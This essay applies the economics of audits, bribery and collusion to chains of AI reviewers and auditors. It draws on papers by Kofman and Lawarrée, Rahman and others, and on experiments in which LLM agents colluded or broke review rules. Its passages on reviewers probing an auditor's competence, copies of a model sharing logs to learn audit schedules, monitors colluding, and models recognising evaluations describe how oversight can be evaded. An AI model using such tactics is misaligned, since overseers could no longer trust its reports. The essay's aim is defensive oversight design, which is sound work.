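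Suppose that catching the smuggler counts as −0.5 for the officer instead of 1, with two nights, one patrol and the smuggler's payoffs unchanged. If the officer can't commit, the smuggler goes on the first night with probability 2/3, and the officer's average score is −2/3. Suppose the officer instead commits to a wheel that calls for a patrol on the first night with probability slightly above 1/3. The smuggler then does slightly better by waiting, and goes on the second night only if the patrol has already taken place. The officer's average score rises to about −1/3, although patrols are almost as frequent as before.

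The wheel works because the officer no longer chooses which night to patrol. If the officer could choose and expected the smuggler to wait on the first night, the officer would do better to save the patrol for the second. The smuggler would foresee this and go on the first night.

An overseer is likewise tempted to skip costly audits. Suppose an audit costs the overseer 1, exposing a neglected review is worth 20, and auditing a neglected batch exposes the neglect half the time. If the reviewer always does its duty, every audit wastes 1, so the overseer would rather not audit at all. But if the reviewer expects no audits, it will neglect its work. Without commitment, in equilibrium the overseer audits 20% of the batches and the reviewer neglects 10%. An audit then brings the overseer an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, which equals its cost. If the overseer can bind itself to audit slightly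 more than 20%, the reviewer stops neglecting batches, and the number of audits hardly changes.

After a long run of clean audits, overseers will be tempted to cut the audit budget. They can guard against this by automating the draw, setting aside the computing time in advance and publishing how many audits took place. These steps help only if the reviewer's instructions or training reflect them, because otherwise they can't influence its behavior.

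### When to announce where the checks will be

Secrecy can be the wrong choice when there are very few checks. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests to police patrols on a road. If there are enough patrols, keeping their positions secret makes drivers slow down everywhere. If there are too few, drivers accept the small risk of a fine and speed everywhere. The police then do better to announce where they are, which at least slows the traffic there.

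The same is true of tests. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour difficult. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test will cover, while a vaguer standard works better for those who learn easily.

Suppose the overseer can audit only ten of 100 batches. The reviewer does its job on a batch if the chance of an audit is at least 0.2.

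| Overseer's policy | Chance of an audit for each batch that might have one | Batches reviewed properly |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten secret | 10% | 0 |
| Announce all ten | 100% | 10 |
| Announce 50 batches and secretly audit ten of them | 20% | 50 |

The mixed policy works much better than the others because it spreads the audits over as many batches as possible while still giving the reviewer enough reason to review each one properly. With 20 audits, the overseer could include all 100 batches and would have no reason to announce more than the audit rate. If a proper review took the reviewer 3 units of effort instead of 1, the necessary chance of an audit would rise to 0.6, and ten audits could protect only 16 batches. The greater effort is a reason to concentrate the audits on fewer batches, as in Lazear's case of the struggling students.

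The reviewer would neglect all batches outside the announced group, so the overseer should choose the group by how much harm a fault could do. The group might include all code that handles payments and leave out changes to the colours of a web page.

### Testing the auditor

So far, the reviewer has known how likely the auditor is to catch neglect. In practice it may have to find out, and one way is to break the rules. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) analyses a monitor that may or may not be able to detect misconduct. Neither the monitor nor the agent it watches knows whether it can. Each time the agent gets away with misconduct, both become more doubtful of the monitor's ability. The agent then has less to fear, and the monitor eventually stops keeping its skills up to date. Marinovic and Szydlowski see this pattern in corporate scandals such as Enron,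 where misconduct went on for years despite monitoring.

A reviewer can have a strong incentive to test its monitor. Suppose the auditor audits every review, but the reviewer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the auditor is competent. A competent auditor catches neglect half the time, and an incompetent one never does. Neglecting a single batch saves the reviewer 1 but lowers its payoff by 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 on average, so a reviewer with only one batch does not neglect it.

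A reviewer with many batches ahead may instead neglect them until the auditor catches it, and review properly after that. A competent auditor catches it after two batches on average, so the reviewer saves 2 and loses 10. If the auditor is incompetent, the reviewer saves 1 on every batch. The plan is therefore worthwhile once the reviewer and auditor share more than about eight batches.

Every escape also makes the next violation more attractive.

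| Neglected batches that escaped detection | Reviewer's belief that the auditor is competent | Expected loss from neglecting the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.6 |

After escaping an audit three times, even a reviewer that thinks no further than the next batch will neglect that batch. Keeping the audit rate secret would encourage similar experiments, because a reviewer that suspected the rate was low could gain by finding out. The overseer should announce the rate and keep secret only which batches are drawn for audit.

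Marinovic and Szydlowski find that limiting how long a monitor serves reduces misconduct, because the agent has less time to profit from what it learns. Term limits may also prevent bribery, because in their model new monitors refuse bribes, but those that have served a long time without detecting anything start to accept them. An overseer can replace an AI auditor with a different model far more easily than a company can replace its board. The overseer could also show that the auditor is competent, for instance by staging misconduct for it to catch.

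In the model, several agents who answer to one monitor and face separate penalties misbehave less, because each would rather learn from the others' experiments than take the risk itself. Copies of an AI reviewer with a shared goal would not hold back this way. If a hundred copies each reviewed one batch and shared a log, they would have as much to gain from an experiment as one reviewer with a hundred batches.

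In the same model, nobody breaks the rules when the monitor's reputation is very high, so the monitor has nothing to detect and earns no rewards. It then lets its skills decline until its reputation has fallen far enough for misconduct to resume. An AI auditor's weights don't decay, but it can fall behind as the models it audits improve, and an overseer who has seen no violations for a year may see little reason to pay for a better auditor.

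### Keeping the draw secret from AI monitors

The overseer should make the draw outside the chain, using an ordinary random number generator under its control. If the overseer asks the auditor to choose the batches instead, a reviewer built from the same model may be able to predict the choice, and an auditor that wants to protect the reviewer can choose batches it knows are clean. If the monitors might doubt that the draw is fair, the overseer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the generator's starting number before the reviews begin and reveal the number after the audits. Anyone can then confirm that the overseer didn't change it.

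Shared logs are a more likely source of leaks. If the reviewer can read the auditor's entries, it can tell when an audit has taken place. This is dangerous under a quota, because the reviewer can work out how many audits remain. It is nearly harmless if the overseer decides at random, separately for each batch, whether to audit it. If the reviewer learns of an audit before finishing its review, the leak is harmful under any schedule, because the reviewer can then work carefully on that batch alone.

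Old audit records can also end up in a later model's training data, where they would reveal any pattern in the schedule, even one that no monitor could see at the time. Suppose half the batches are large and half are small, and the overseer audits 30% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. The overall rate is 20%, but a reviewer that has learned the pattern will neglect every small batch. To prevent this, the rate must be at least 20% for every kind of batch that the reviewer can recognise. A later model could learn little from the records of such a schedule except how often the auditor misses neglect and the audit rate, which the overseer should announce anyway.

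A model's response to a secret schedule also depends on whether probabilities affect its behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cooperated just as much when the stated chance of another round was zero, might review carefully whenever audits are mentioned, even if they are rare. GPT-4o mini, which hardly adjusted to the expected length of a match, might behave the same way whether the overseer audited 2% or 50% of batches. An overseer can test for this by announcing different audit rates to copies of the same reviewer and comparing how many faults they miss.

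## A final auditor nobody can identify

The worker can still pay the auditor to keep quiet about a batch, even if a secret schedule hides which batches the auditor will check. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies how an overseer can get honest reports when every available monitor would take a bribe. It proposes having two monitors check the same worker. In the cheaper version, the second monitor only sometimes knows that it comes last, and the worker never knows whether the monitor has this information.

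Suppose the worker has cut corners, which is worth 10 to it if nobody reports the violation. Each monitor checks the code without effort, always finds the truth and gets evidence of it. A monitor can hide a violation but can't invent one. With a single monitor, the overseer would have to offer a reward of 10 to get a report.

### Two monitors at the same time

In the simpler design, both monitors examine the code and report at the same time. If their reports conflict, the overseer rewards the monitor that has evidence and penalises the other. If the reports agree, neither gets anything. Let the reward and the penalty both be 6. The worker will spend at most 10 on bribes, so it can offer each monitor 5. The table shows a monitor's payoff.

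| Monitor's own choice | The other reports the violation | The other hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the violation | 0 | 6 |
| Hide it | −1 | 5 |

Each monitor does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report, although each would get 5 if both kept silent. The overseer has put the monitors in a prisoner's dilemma and benefits when they defect on each other. Splitting the money unequally doesn't help the worker, because each monitor would need at least 6 to stay silent, or 12 in total.

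The reward has to exceed only half of the worker's gain, instead of all of it, and the overseer never pays it because the reports always agree. Giving the reward to the monitor with evidence also matters. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) instead proposes rewarding auditors for voting with the consensus, in committees that audit skills, which are packages that extend what an AI agent can do. In that paper, truthful voting is the only stable strategy as long as the reward exceeds the bribe and the penalty exceeds the reward. But a worker that bribed most of the committee would control the consensus, and its bribes could exceed the reward if it had enough to gain.

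Kofman and Lawarrée warn that the two monitors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. They consider both problems manageable for an organisation with a large pool of monitors. The bigger drawback is the cost of two full checks in every case.

### Sending the second monitor only some of the time

To save money, the overseer can send one monitor first. If it reports a violation, the case ends. If it reports nothing, the overseer sends a second monitor half the time. If the second monitor reports a violation, it receives the reward, and the first keeps its bribe but suffers the penalty. The worker then loses both its gain of 10 and the bribe it paid.

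Kofman and Lawarrée show that a heavier penalty does not make up for the less frequent second check if the overseer either always or never tells the second monitor its position.

Suppose first that the overseer never tells monitors whether they are first or second, the reward is 9, and the worker offers every monitor the same bribe. If monitors expect each other to accept, half of first visits are followed by a second, so a monitor has a 1/3 chance of being second. Refusing the bribe earns the reward only in that case, because a first monitor has no earlier lie to expose. Refusing is therefore worth 9/3 = 3 on average, and a monitor does better by accepting any bribe above 3. The worker pays 1.5 bribes on average, so with a gain of 10 it can afford up to 10/1.5 = 6.67 for each. If the bribe is 4, the worker spends 6 on average and keeps 4.

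The penalty doesn't affect this calculation, however large it is, because nobody exposes the first monitor if every monitor takes the bribe. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium if the penalty is large enough. For example, a first monitor that expects its successor to be honest half the time would turn down a bribe of 10 if being exposed meant a penalty of 25. But Kofman and Lawarrée expect the corrupt equilibrium to prevail, because the worker and both monitors are better off in it.

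Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits of AI systems partly because uncertainty makes collusion harder to sustain. In this example, the monitors don't know their position or whether another check will follow, yet collusion survives. Hiding every monitor's position can prevent neglect, but it does not rule out bribery.

If the overseer always tells the second monitor its position, the monitor knows that reporting the violation will earn it 9, so it demands at least 9 to stay silent. The worker will pay that because silence is worth 10 to it. The first monitor foresees that the worker will buy off the second, so it accepts a token bribe. This is backward induction from a known last monitor, with bribery in place of neglect. Again, the penalty has no effect because nobody expects to suffer it.

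A reward above 10 would prevent this, but Kofman and Lawarrée rule it out. If the overseer paid 12 for exposing something worth 10 to the worker, the worker and a monitor could gain by arranging a report and sharing the extra 2. When the overseer never reveals positions, the reward would have to exceed 20.

### Telling the second monitor half the time

Suppose the overseer tells the second monitor its position half the time and hides from the worker whether it has done so. The reward is still 9, and the penalty is 25. An informed monitor will stay silent only for a bribe of at least 9. An uninformed one might accept less, but the worker can't tell which kind it is facing. The worker can try to bribe both kinds in three ways.

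| Worker's plan | What it would need to pay | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| The same small bribe for both | 6.8 each | 6 each |
| 9 for both | 13.5 on average | 10 |
| A smaller bribe for the first, 9 for the second | 12.5 on average | 10 |

An informed monitor will report the violation despite a small bribe, so an uninformed monitor risks a penalty by accepting one. It has a 0.8 chance of being first, and an informed monitor then follows with probability 0.25, so its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.25 × 25 = 5. It also gives up a 0.2 chance of earning 9, worth 1.8, so it would need a bribe of at least 6.8. The worker keeps its gain of 10 only if no informed monitor comes, which happens 75% of the time. That gives it an expected 7.5 to spend on an average of 1.25 bribes, or 6 per bribe, which is less than the monitor would need.

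The third plan fails because the worker can't credibly tell a monitor which position it holds. After bribing the first monitor, the worker would be tempted to tell the second that it was also first and offer it the smaller bribe. An uninformed monitor would believe this, while an informed one would report the violation. On average, the lie would cost the worker half the smaller bribe plus half of the 10 it loses when reported. Telling the truth and paying the second monitor 9 costs no more than lying only if the smaller bribe is at least 8. But paying the first monitor 8 and, half the time, a second monitor 9 costs 12.5 on average, which is more than the 10 the worker would lose by being reported.

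The reward has to be above 8, because at exactly 8 the third plan would break even. A reward above 5 is enough to defeat the first plan, and one above 6.67 is enough to defeat the second. The penalty now matters too, and with a reward of 9 it must exceed 21, or the worker could afford the small bribes.

The next table applies Kofman and Lawarrée's conditions to other probabilities that the second monitor is told its position. "Impossible" means no reward up to 10 would rule out collusion.

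| Chance of telling the second monitor | Reward needed with a penalty of 25 | Reward needed with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.2 | Impossible | Above 7.1 |
| 0.5 | Above 8 | Above 8 |
| 0.8 | Above 9.1 | Above 9.1 |
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

If the overseer rarely tells the second monitor, a first monitor that takes a bribe risks little unless the penalty is severe. If the overseer nearly always tells the second monitor, the worker gains little by lying about positions, so both monitors can believe what the worker tells them and the third plan becomes cheaper.

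A heavier penalty also allows fewer second checks. If the overseer sends the second monitor in one case in ten and tells it half the time, a reward of 9.6 and a penalty of 200 are enough. One hundred cases then need at most about 110 checks, compared with 200 in the simultaneous design. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest using their method where outsiders can't do the auditing. Their example is the US tax authority, whose agents could not legally release tax-return information outside the Treasury.

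The overseer has no reason to depart from its policy on telling the second monitor, because the first monitor never takes a bribe in equilibrium. The overseer might still be tempted to save resources by not sending a second monitor that would find nothing.

The proof considers only equilibria in which uninformed monitors either always take bribes or never do, so it doesn't exclude occasional bribery. It also assumes that checks take no effort. Suppose a check instead lowers a monitor's payoff by 1. A second monitor told that it comes last would then check only if it thought it had at least a 1/9 chance of exposing a lie and earning the reward of 9. If the design works, there are no lies to expose, so the monitor stops checking and bribery becomes safe again.

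### A secret reward

The overseer can also hide how much a monitor gains from honesty. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a worker that knows how much a report would hurt it but not how large a bribe the monitor would accept. They build on work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort on how private information interferes with collusion.

Suppose a report would cost the worker 10. If everybody knows that the monitor's reward for reporting is 5, a bribe just above 5 always works and saves the worker almost 5. Suppose the overseer instead draws the reward at random between 0 and 10 and reveals it only to the monitor. A bribe of *b* then succeeds with probability *b*/10, and the worker's average saving is

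(10 − *b*) × *b*/10.

This is highest when *b* is 5. The monitor then refuses half the time, and the worker saves only 2.5 on average, although the average reward is still 5.

In Ortner and Chassang's model, the monitor's incentive is the wage it would lose if the overseer caught it lying. Suppose cutting corners brings the worker 5 and a report still costs it 10. If everybody knows how much monitors would lose by lying, that loss must be 5 for the bribe to use up the worker's gain. If the worker doesn't know how much a given monitor would lose, half the monitors can stand to lose 5 and the other half nothing. When the worker offers almost nothing, half the monitors report it, which costs it 5 on average. When it offers 5, every monitor accepts, but the bribe costs 5. Either way, the worker gains nothing by cutting corners. Secrecy therefore lowers the average loss that monitors must face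 from 5 to 2.5, and the best random distribution lowers it to about 1.5.

Undercover officers work in a similar way. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell officers from ordinary inspectors had to consider that even a generous offer might go to an officer.

Random rewards can backfire if monitors already differ in ways the worker can't see. Suppose each monitor has a private reluctance to take bribes, which adds to the amount it demands. Let the chance that this reluctance is below *x* be (*x*/10)², so high values are more common than low ones. With a known reward of 4, the worker's best offer is 8, which saves it 0.32 on average. If the overseer secretly gives half the monitors a reward of 8 and the rest nothing, the average reward is still 4, but the best offer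 falls to 6.67 and the saving rises to 0.74. This is because the worker can now bribe some of the monitors much more cheaply.

Ortner and Chassang prove that random rewards help if, under a known reward, the worker's best bribe is at most half of what a report would cost it. The best bribe was exactly half of that cost in the first example and 80% of it in the second.

An overseer can rarely observe bribes, but it can learn from monitors' reports. Ortner and Chassang compare monitors that have different incentives under the same policy, rather than relying on the total number of reports, which depends on both how many violations occur and how many monitors report them. Suppose monitors with secret rewards of 0, 5 and 10 report violations in 2%, 5% and 9% of cases. The lowest and highest groups average 5.5%, more than the middle group's 5%, so moving a few monitors from the middle to the two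 extremes should reduce violations. This inference holds only for small changes, because after a large one the worker would also change the bribes it offers.

### Payments that make every bribe a bad deal

*Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) constructs secret payments that can defeat every bribe. Suppose the code is faulty and the worker would gain 10 if the code passed as sound. The overseer asks both the worker and the monitor for a verdict and penalises both heavily if they disagree. The overseer also tosses a coin and shows the result only to the monitor.

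If the coin lands heads, the verdict "sound" brings the monitor 5.5 and costs the worker 11, while "faulty" costs the monitor 5.5 and brings the worker 11. If it lands tails, the payments for the two verdicts are swapped. The table shows what each party would gain if both said "sound" instead of telling the truth.

| Coin | Monitor's gain from the lie | Worker's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11 | −12 |
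| Tails | −11 | 32 |

The monitor accepts a bribe below 11 only after heads, when the lie would cost the worker 12. It always accepts a bribe above 11, but the worker gains only 10 on average from the lie. After heads, the monitor might offer to pay the worker to lie, but it would pay at most 11, less than the 12 the worker would lose. So both do better by telling the truth, and the secret payments cancel out on average.

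The worker is like a buyer in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers about the cars' quality. If a seller readily accepts a low price, the car is probably a "lemon". Similarly, a monitor that readily accepts a small bribe is one whose silence would hurt the worker.

The method works only if the overseer controls payments to both parties and the monitor cares only about what it is paid. Von Negenborn and Pollrich show that no side deal can upset the honest equilibrium, but they don't rule out other equilibria with collusion. The worker and monitor must also agree on the bribe before the worker can learn how the coin landed. If they could make the payment conditional on the result, both could gain by agreeing to lie only after tails, with the worker paying the monitor 20. A program that automatically carried out such an agreement between AI systems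 would defeat the method.

### Would a reward move an AI auditor?

These schemes depend on monitors that act as though they wanted the reward. *Breaking the Secret* tested its rules for reporting collusion in simulations with ten agents, using models from the Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families. The agents put down deposits that they lost if another agent exposed them. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised the GPT agents' collusion rate from 53% to 67%. Without the reward, the DeepSeek agents still had a collusion rate of 53% with a deposit of 4,000, so the heavy penalty did not make up for the missing reward.

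The rules also hid which agent had made a report. With a deposit of 1,000, removing this protection raised the DeepSeek agents' collusion rate from 63% to 85%. This suggests that secrecy after a report can matter to AI agents, but Kofman and Lawarrée's design depends on secrecy beforehand. Even with the protection, 63% is a high rate, since agents always do better to report under this mechanism, according to the paper's theory.

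One reason for the gap may be that models don't work out what a rule implies. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose between truthful and misleading reports under two audit rules, one that rewarded concealment and one that rewarded honesty. When the prompt stated the expected payoff of each choice, the models nearly always picked the one with the higher payoff under either rule. When they had to infer the payoffs from the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

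Kofman and Lawarrée's design requires a lot of such inference. An uninformed monitor has to work out its chance of being first and the chance that an informed monitor will follow. The overseer could do this calculation for the monitor. In the example, the overseer could tell the monitor in its instructions that accepting a bribe carries an expected penalty of 5, even if all other uninformed monitors accept bribes too. This would not reveal the monitor's position.

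In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested how models respond to penalties after they have repeatedly broken a rule. Pairs of agents checked each other's work on computer code. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were always too long for the agents' messages. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, so agents earned points by accepting good work without the log. After both agents in a pair had done this twice, Cahyono introduced a 10-point penalty for each acceptance without the log. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule.

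| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model. But it only cancelled the reward for accepting correct work, so an agent that trusted its partner would have scored 0 whether it accepted or rejected the work. A stronger incentive might have had more effect. The audit message had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna, even though the penalty was the same size.

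The agents may have broken the rule mostly out of a shared habit of relying on summaries, rather than to protect each other. When Cahyono made room for the complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. Cahyono calls their behaviour collusion because both agents broke the rule, but the experiment is better evidence about whether penalties change a model's habits than about whether they prevent bribery.

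Cahyono's experiment also supports using a final auditor with no history in the case. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory of earlier work. When the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the complete log, although its partner often still did. When the rewards continued, the newcomer at first rejected such work but often learned to accept it, and within five rounds 43 of 60 pairs were breaking the rule together again. An auditor that started afresh in each case would not have time to learn this.

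### Keeping the worker in the dark

Kofman and Lawarrée's design fails if the worker can find out whether the second monitor is informed. If the reward is 9, the worker would then pay 9 to an informed monitor and 1.8 to an uninformed one. Nobody would expose the first monitor, so it would accept 1.8 as well. The bribes would cost 1.8 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 on average, well below the worker's gain of 10.

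Asking the monitor what it knows wouldn't help the worker much, because an uninformed monitor could claim to be informed to get a bigger bribe. The worker therefore has no reason to believe a monitor that makes this claim. Ortner and Chassang make a similar point about secret rewards, where monitors with little to gain from honesty benefit from looking like those with a lot to gain. The worker could learn the secret this way only if the monitor can prove what it knows.

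People can rarely prove that their employer is watching them closely. But AI agents may share logs or files, and an agent that can open another's instructions can see whether that other agent comes last. The overseer should therefore tell the second monitor its position through a channel that no other agent can read, and make the message look the same from outside whether or not it reveals the position.

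### An auditor with its own goals

A second monitor that shares the worker's goal will keep silent without a bribe, and a small share of such monitors is enough to defeat Kofman and Lawarrée's design in the running example. Let *h* be the chance that an informed second monitor keeps silent for nothing, and suppose the uninformed monitors know this and care only about their own payoffs. Their expected penalty for taking a bribe falls from 5 to 5(1 − *h*), so they demand 6.8 − 5*h*. The worker can afford more than before, 6 + 2*h* per bribe, because it keeps its gain more often. The design therefore works only if

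6.8 − 5*h* > 6 + 2*h*,

or if *h* is below about 0.11. A penalty of 100 would raise this limit to about 0.72, but an overseer would need some evidence of how often its auditors keep silent before relying on either figure.

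## Planted violations that test the monitors

When a remedy works, the monitors have few violations to find. If checking takes effort, they then have little reason to check, which was one weakness of Kofman and Lawarrée's design.

The running example has the same problem. It assumes that a dutiful inspector catches an idle auditor half the time. But an auditor that approves every review unread gives the right verdict on every honest review, so an inspector that redoes its audits can catch it only when a review is bad. If 2% of reviews are bad, the auditor loses at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 on average by skipping the audits, and it saves 1. Even if the inspector never misses anything, auditing is worthwhile only when at least 10% of reviews are bad.

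Strulovici (2016) explains in *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* that longer chains make this worse. Each monitor that investigates a case and finds nothing makes guilt seem less likely, so the next monitor has less reason to reopen it. Suppose the worker is guilty in 10% of cases, a check finds existing evidence half the time, and finding it earns a reward of 50.

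| Earlier checks that found nothing | Chance that the worker is guilty | Average reward from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.3 |

If a check costs 1, the third monitor won't check. The second can then invent evidence or sell its silence without risk. Doubling the reward would get only about one more level of monitors to check. Once bribes are possible too, nobody makes any effort, as in Strulovici's chain of accusers.

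### A test with a known answer

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes giving the monitor violations to find. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a clerk to count the money in the till every night and compare it with the customers' bills. If the owner pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, the clerk can report one without counting. If the pay is the same whatever the clerk reports, the clerk has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

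The owner sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, the clerk gets paid only for reporting a mismatch, and on other nights only for reporting that the till is correct. The clerk has to count the money to know which report will earn the wage.

In a second version, the overseer usually tells the worker to do its job but occasionally tells it, in secret, to break the rule. Suppose the overseer of the code-writing chain plants a violation this way in 5% of cases and uses only one monitor, a reviewer that always detects a violation if it looks. Looking lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1. The reviewer gets a bonus for reporting a planted violation and a penalty for reporting a violation when the worker was told to do its job.

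If the worker otherwise obeys, a reviewer that looks earns the bonus in 5% of cases, so the bonus must be at least 20 to cover the cost of looking, which is 1 per case. The reviewer could also report a violation every time without looking. That would save it 1 per case but bring a penalty in 95% of cases, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05. With exactly these amounts, the reviewer does equally well whatever it does, and slightly larger amounts make honest work the best choice.

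| Reviewer's choice | Average payoff with a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1.05 | Average payoff with a bonus of 22 and a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Look and report truthfully | 0 | 0.1 |
| Approve without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Report a violation without looking | 0 | −0.3 |

The reviewer now has a reason to look even though no other monitor will ever check its work. In Rahman's words, it faces a "trick question", and the overseer already knows the answer. With random audit depth, each monitor works only if it expects the next one to work. Here the reviewer needs to believe only that the overseer plants violations and that the worker carries out its secret instructions. (Rahman concedes that there are also equilibria in which everybody ignores the instructions.)

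The overseer can plant fewer violations if it pays more for each.

| Share of cases with a planted violation | Least bonus | Least penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the bonuses average 1 per case, which equals the reviewer's cost of checking a case. If the reviewer misses half of all violations, the minimum bonus when 5% of cases are planted doubles to 40, and the penalty rises to about 2.1.

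The share of planted violations can never fall to zero, because a reviewer that expected no violations would stop looking, and the worker would then start to cut corners. Rahman therefore calls the result "virtual enforcement", meaning that the overseer can get as close to perfect conduct as its budget for bonuses allows. The planted violations also do some damage, since the worker does a bad job in those cases. Rahman points out that a harmless signal, such as a worker changing the colour of their socks, would work as well. With software, the overseer can remove the planted faults before release.

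In a chain of three monitors, the overseer can test the inspector by having the auditor occasionally approve a bad review. The bonus for catching these approvals then gives the inspector a reason to check the auditor, which would otherwise have to come from another monitor checking the inspector. If neglect at lower levels can be detected only when there was a violation to miss, the overseer has to plant violations at those levels too.

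### Shortcuts that nobody can detect

Rahman also answers the regress problem, in which every guard needs another guard. If the auditor finds a quicker method that produces the same reports as a full audit, equally often, whatever the reviewer does, nobody can detect the shortcut. But it does no harm, because it catches a neglectful reviewer just as often as a full audit would. The same is true of any further shortcut with this property. Since the auditor has a finite number of methods, it eventually reaches one that it cannot improve on without changing its reports in some case. The overseer can plant that case and make the change unprofitable.

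The overseer must plant every kind of violation that matters. If all the planted faults make the program crash, an auditor that runs the program and ignores its security will earn every bonus.

### Tip-offs and corrupt overseers

The scheme fails if the worker tells the reviewer what its instructions were. The reviewer can then give the right answer without checking the work, which saves it 1 per case. The worker can cut corners every time, because the reviewer will report that it complied whenever it was instructed to behave. Both gain, so neither has to pay the other to collude.

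Rahman replies that such a tip is only talk, and that ignoring it is also an equilibrium for the monitor. Different payments can even remove the worker's reason to tell the truth about its instructions. But Rahman admits that with a single worker, no payments can stop the monitor from buying the information. A second worker would make a collusion-proof arrangement possible.

The restaurant owner avoids the problem by being the one who takes the money. An overseer can do the same by inserting a fault after the worker has finished, so that the worker has nothing to reveal. The overseer also doesn't have to tell an AI worker to misbehave, which it might refuse to do.

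Strulovici calls Rahman's scheme ingenious but objects that it is vulnerable to corruption between the overseer and the worker. For instance, after the reviewer reports a planted violation, the overseer could deny having ordered it. The overseer would then avoid paying the bonus of 20 and collect the penalty, and it could share the money with a worker that backed up the lie. A sealed record of the instructions, made before the work starts, would expose the lie. Rahman also describes an arrangement with two workers in which the workers and the monitor pay only each other, so the overseer has no money at stake, although a worker could still bribe it.

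Bribes between the worker and the reviewer create another problem. A worker that was ordered to break the rule has nothing to fear, so it has no reason to offer a bribe. The reviewer can therefore infer from an offer that the violation is real and that reporting it will earn no bonus. To prevent this inference, the overseer has to plant some bribes along with the violations. Police forces have used a similar method. Rahman lists integrity tests in which investigators set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for money.

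### Threat images at airports

Airport baggage screening routinely uses planted violations. Software superimposes an image of a bomb or gun on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a message then tells the screener whether they caught or missed the planted threat. Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration also sends people to smuggle weapons past its screeners. In both cases, the agency knows what the screener should have found, so it doesn't need a second screener to judge the first.

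Experiments suggest that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they aren't trying to save effort. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In a follow-up published in 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues found that the volunteers had become readier to answer that there was no target, not worse at telling targets from other objects. Most attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of images with many targets and full feedback kept the volunteers alert through later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Of these results, this one best supports the use of threat images, although it comes from a laboratory rather than a checkpoint.

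Training can bias an AI monitor toward reporting no fault, much as boredom can bias a human one. If 99% of its practice cases are clean, a model that always answers "no fault found" is right 99% of the time. Planting faults makes the cases more balanced and gives the developer a known answer to score each report against. Since an AI monitor has no salary, this score is the most plausible way to implement Rahman's bonus.

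### Telling a planted case from a real one

Suppose a waiter steals from the till on a night when the owner has taken nothing. The owner expects to hear that the till is correct, so a clerk who reports the mismatch loses the wage. The clerk reports it anyway, believing the owner may have taken the money.

The same is true of the reviewer. With a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1.05, it does better by reporting a violation it has found if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that the overseer planted it. So even a reviewer that is 90% sure the violation is real will report it. A reviewer that is certain it is real won't, and if it can recognise real cases in advance, it won't look at them either. Its record on the planted cases would still be perfect, which would give the overseer false confidence.

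An overseer that can confirm reported faults, for instance by running the code, can reward reports of real faults as well as planted ones. That removes the penalty for an honest report. But if real faults are very rare, the reviewer still has little reason to look for them.

Current models do consider that they might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

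Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Some of this suspicion affects what the model does. For its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the report for including almost nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

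None of these figures shows that a model can tell a planted violation from a real one. To do that, it would have to be less inclined to suspect a test when the violation is real than when it is planted. Suppose again that 5% of cases are planted, and that in 96% of those, something about the case makes the monitor suspect a test before it starts to check. The table shows how this affects the cases that seem ordinary.

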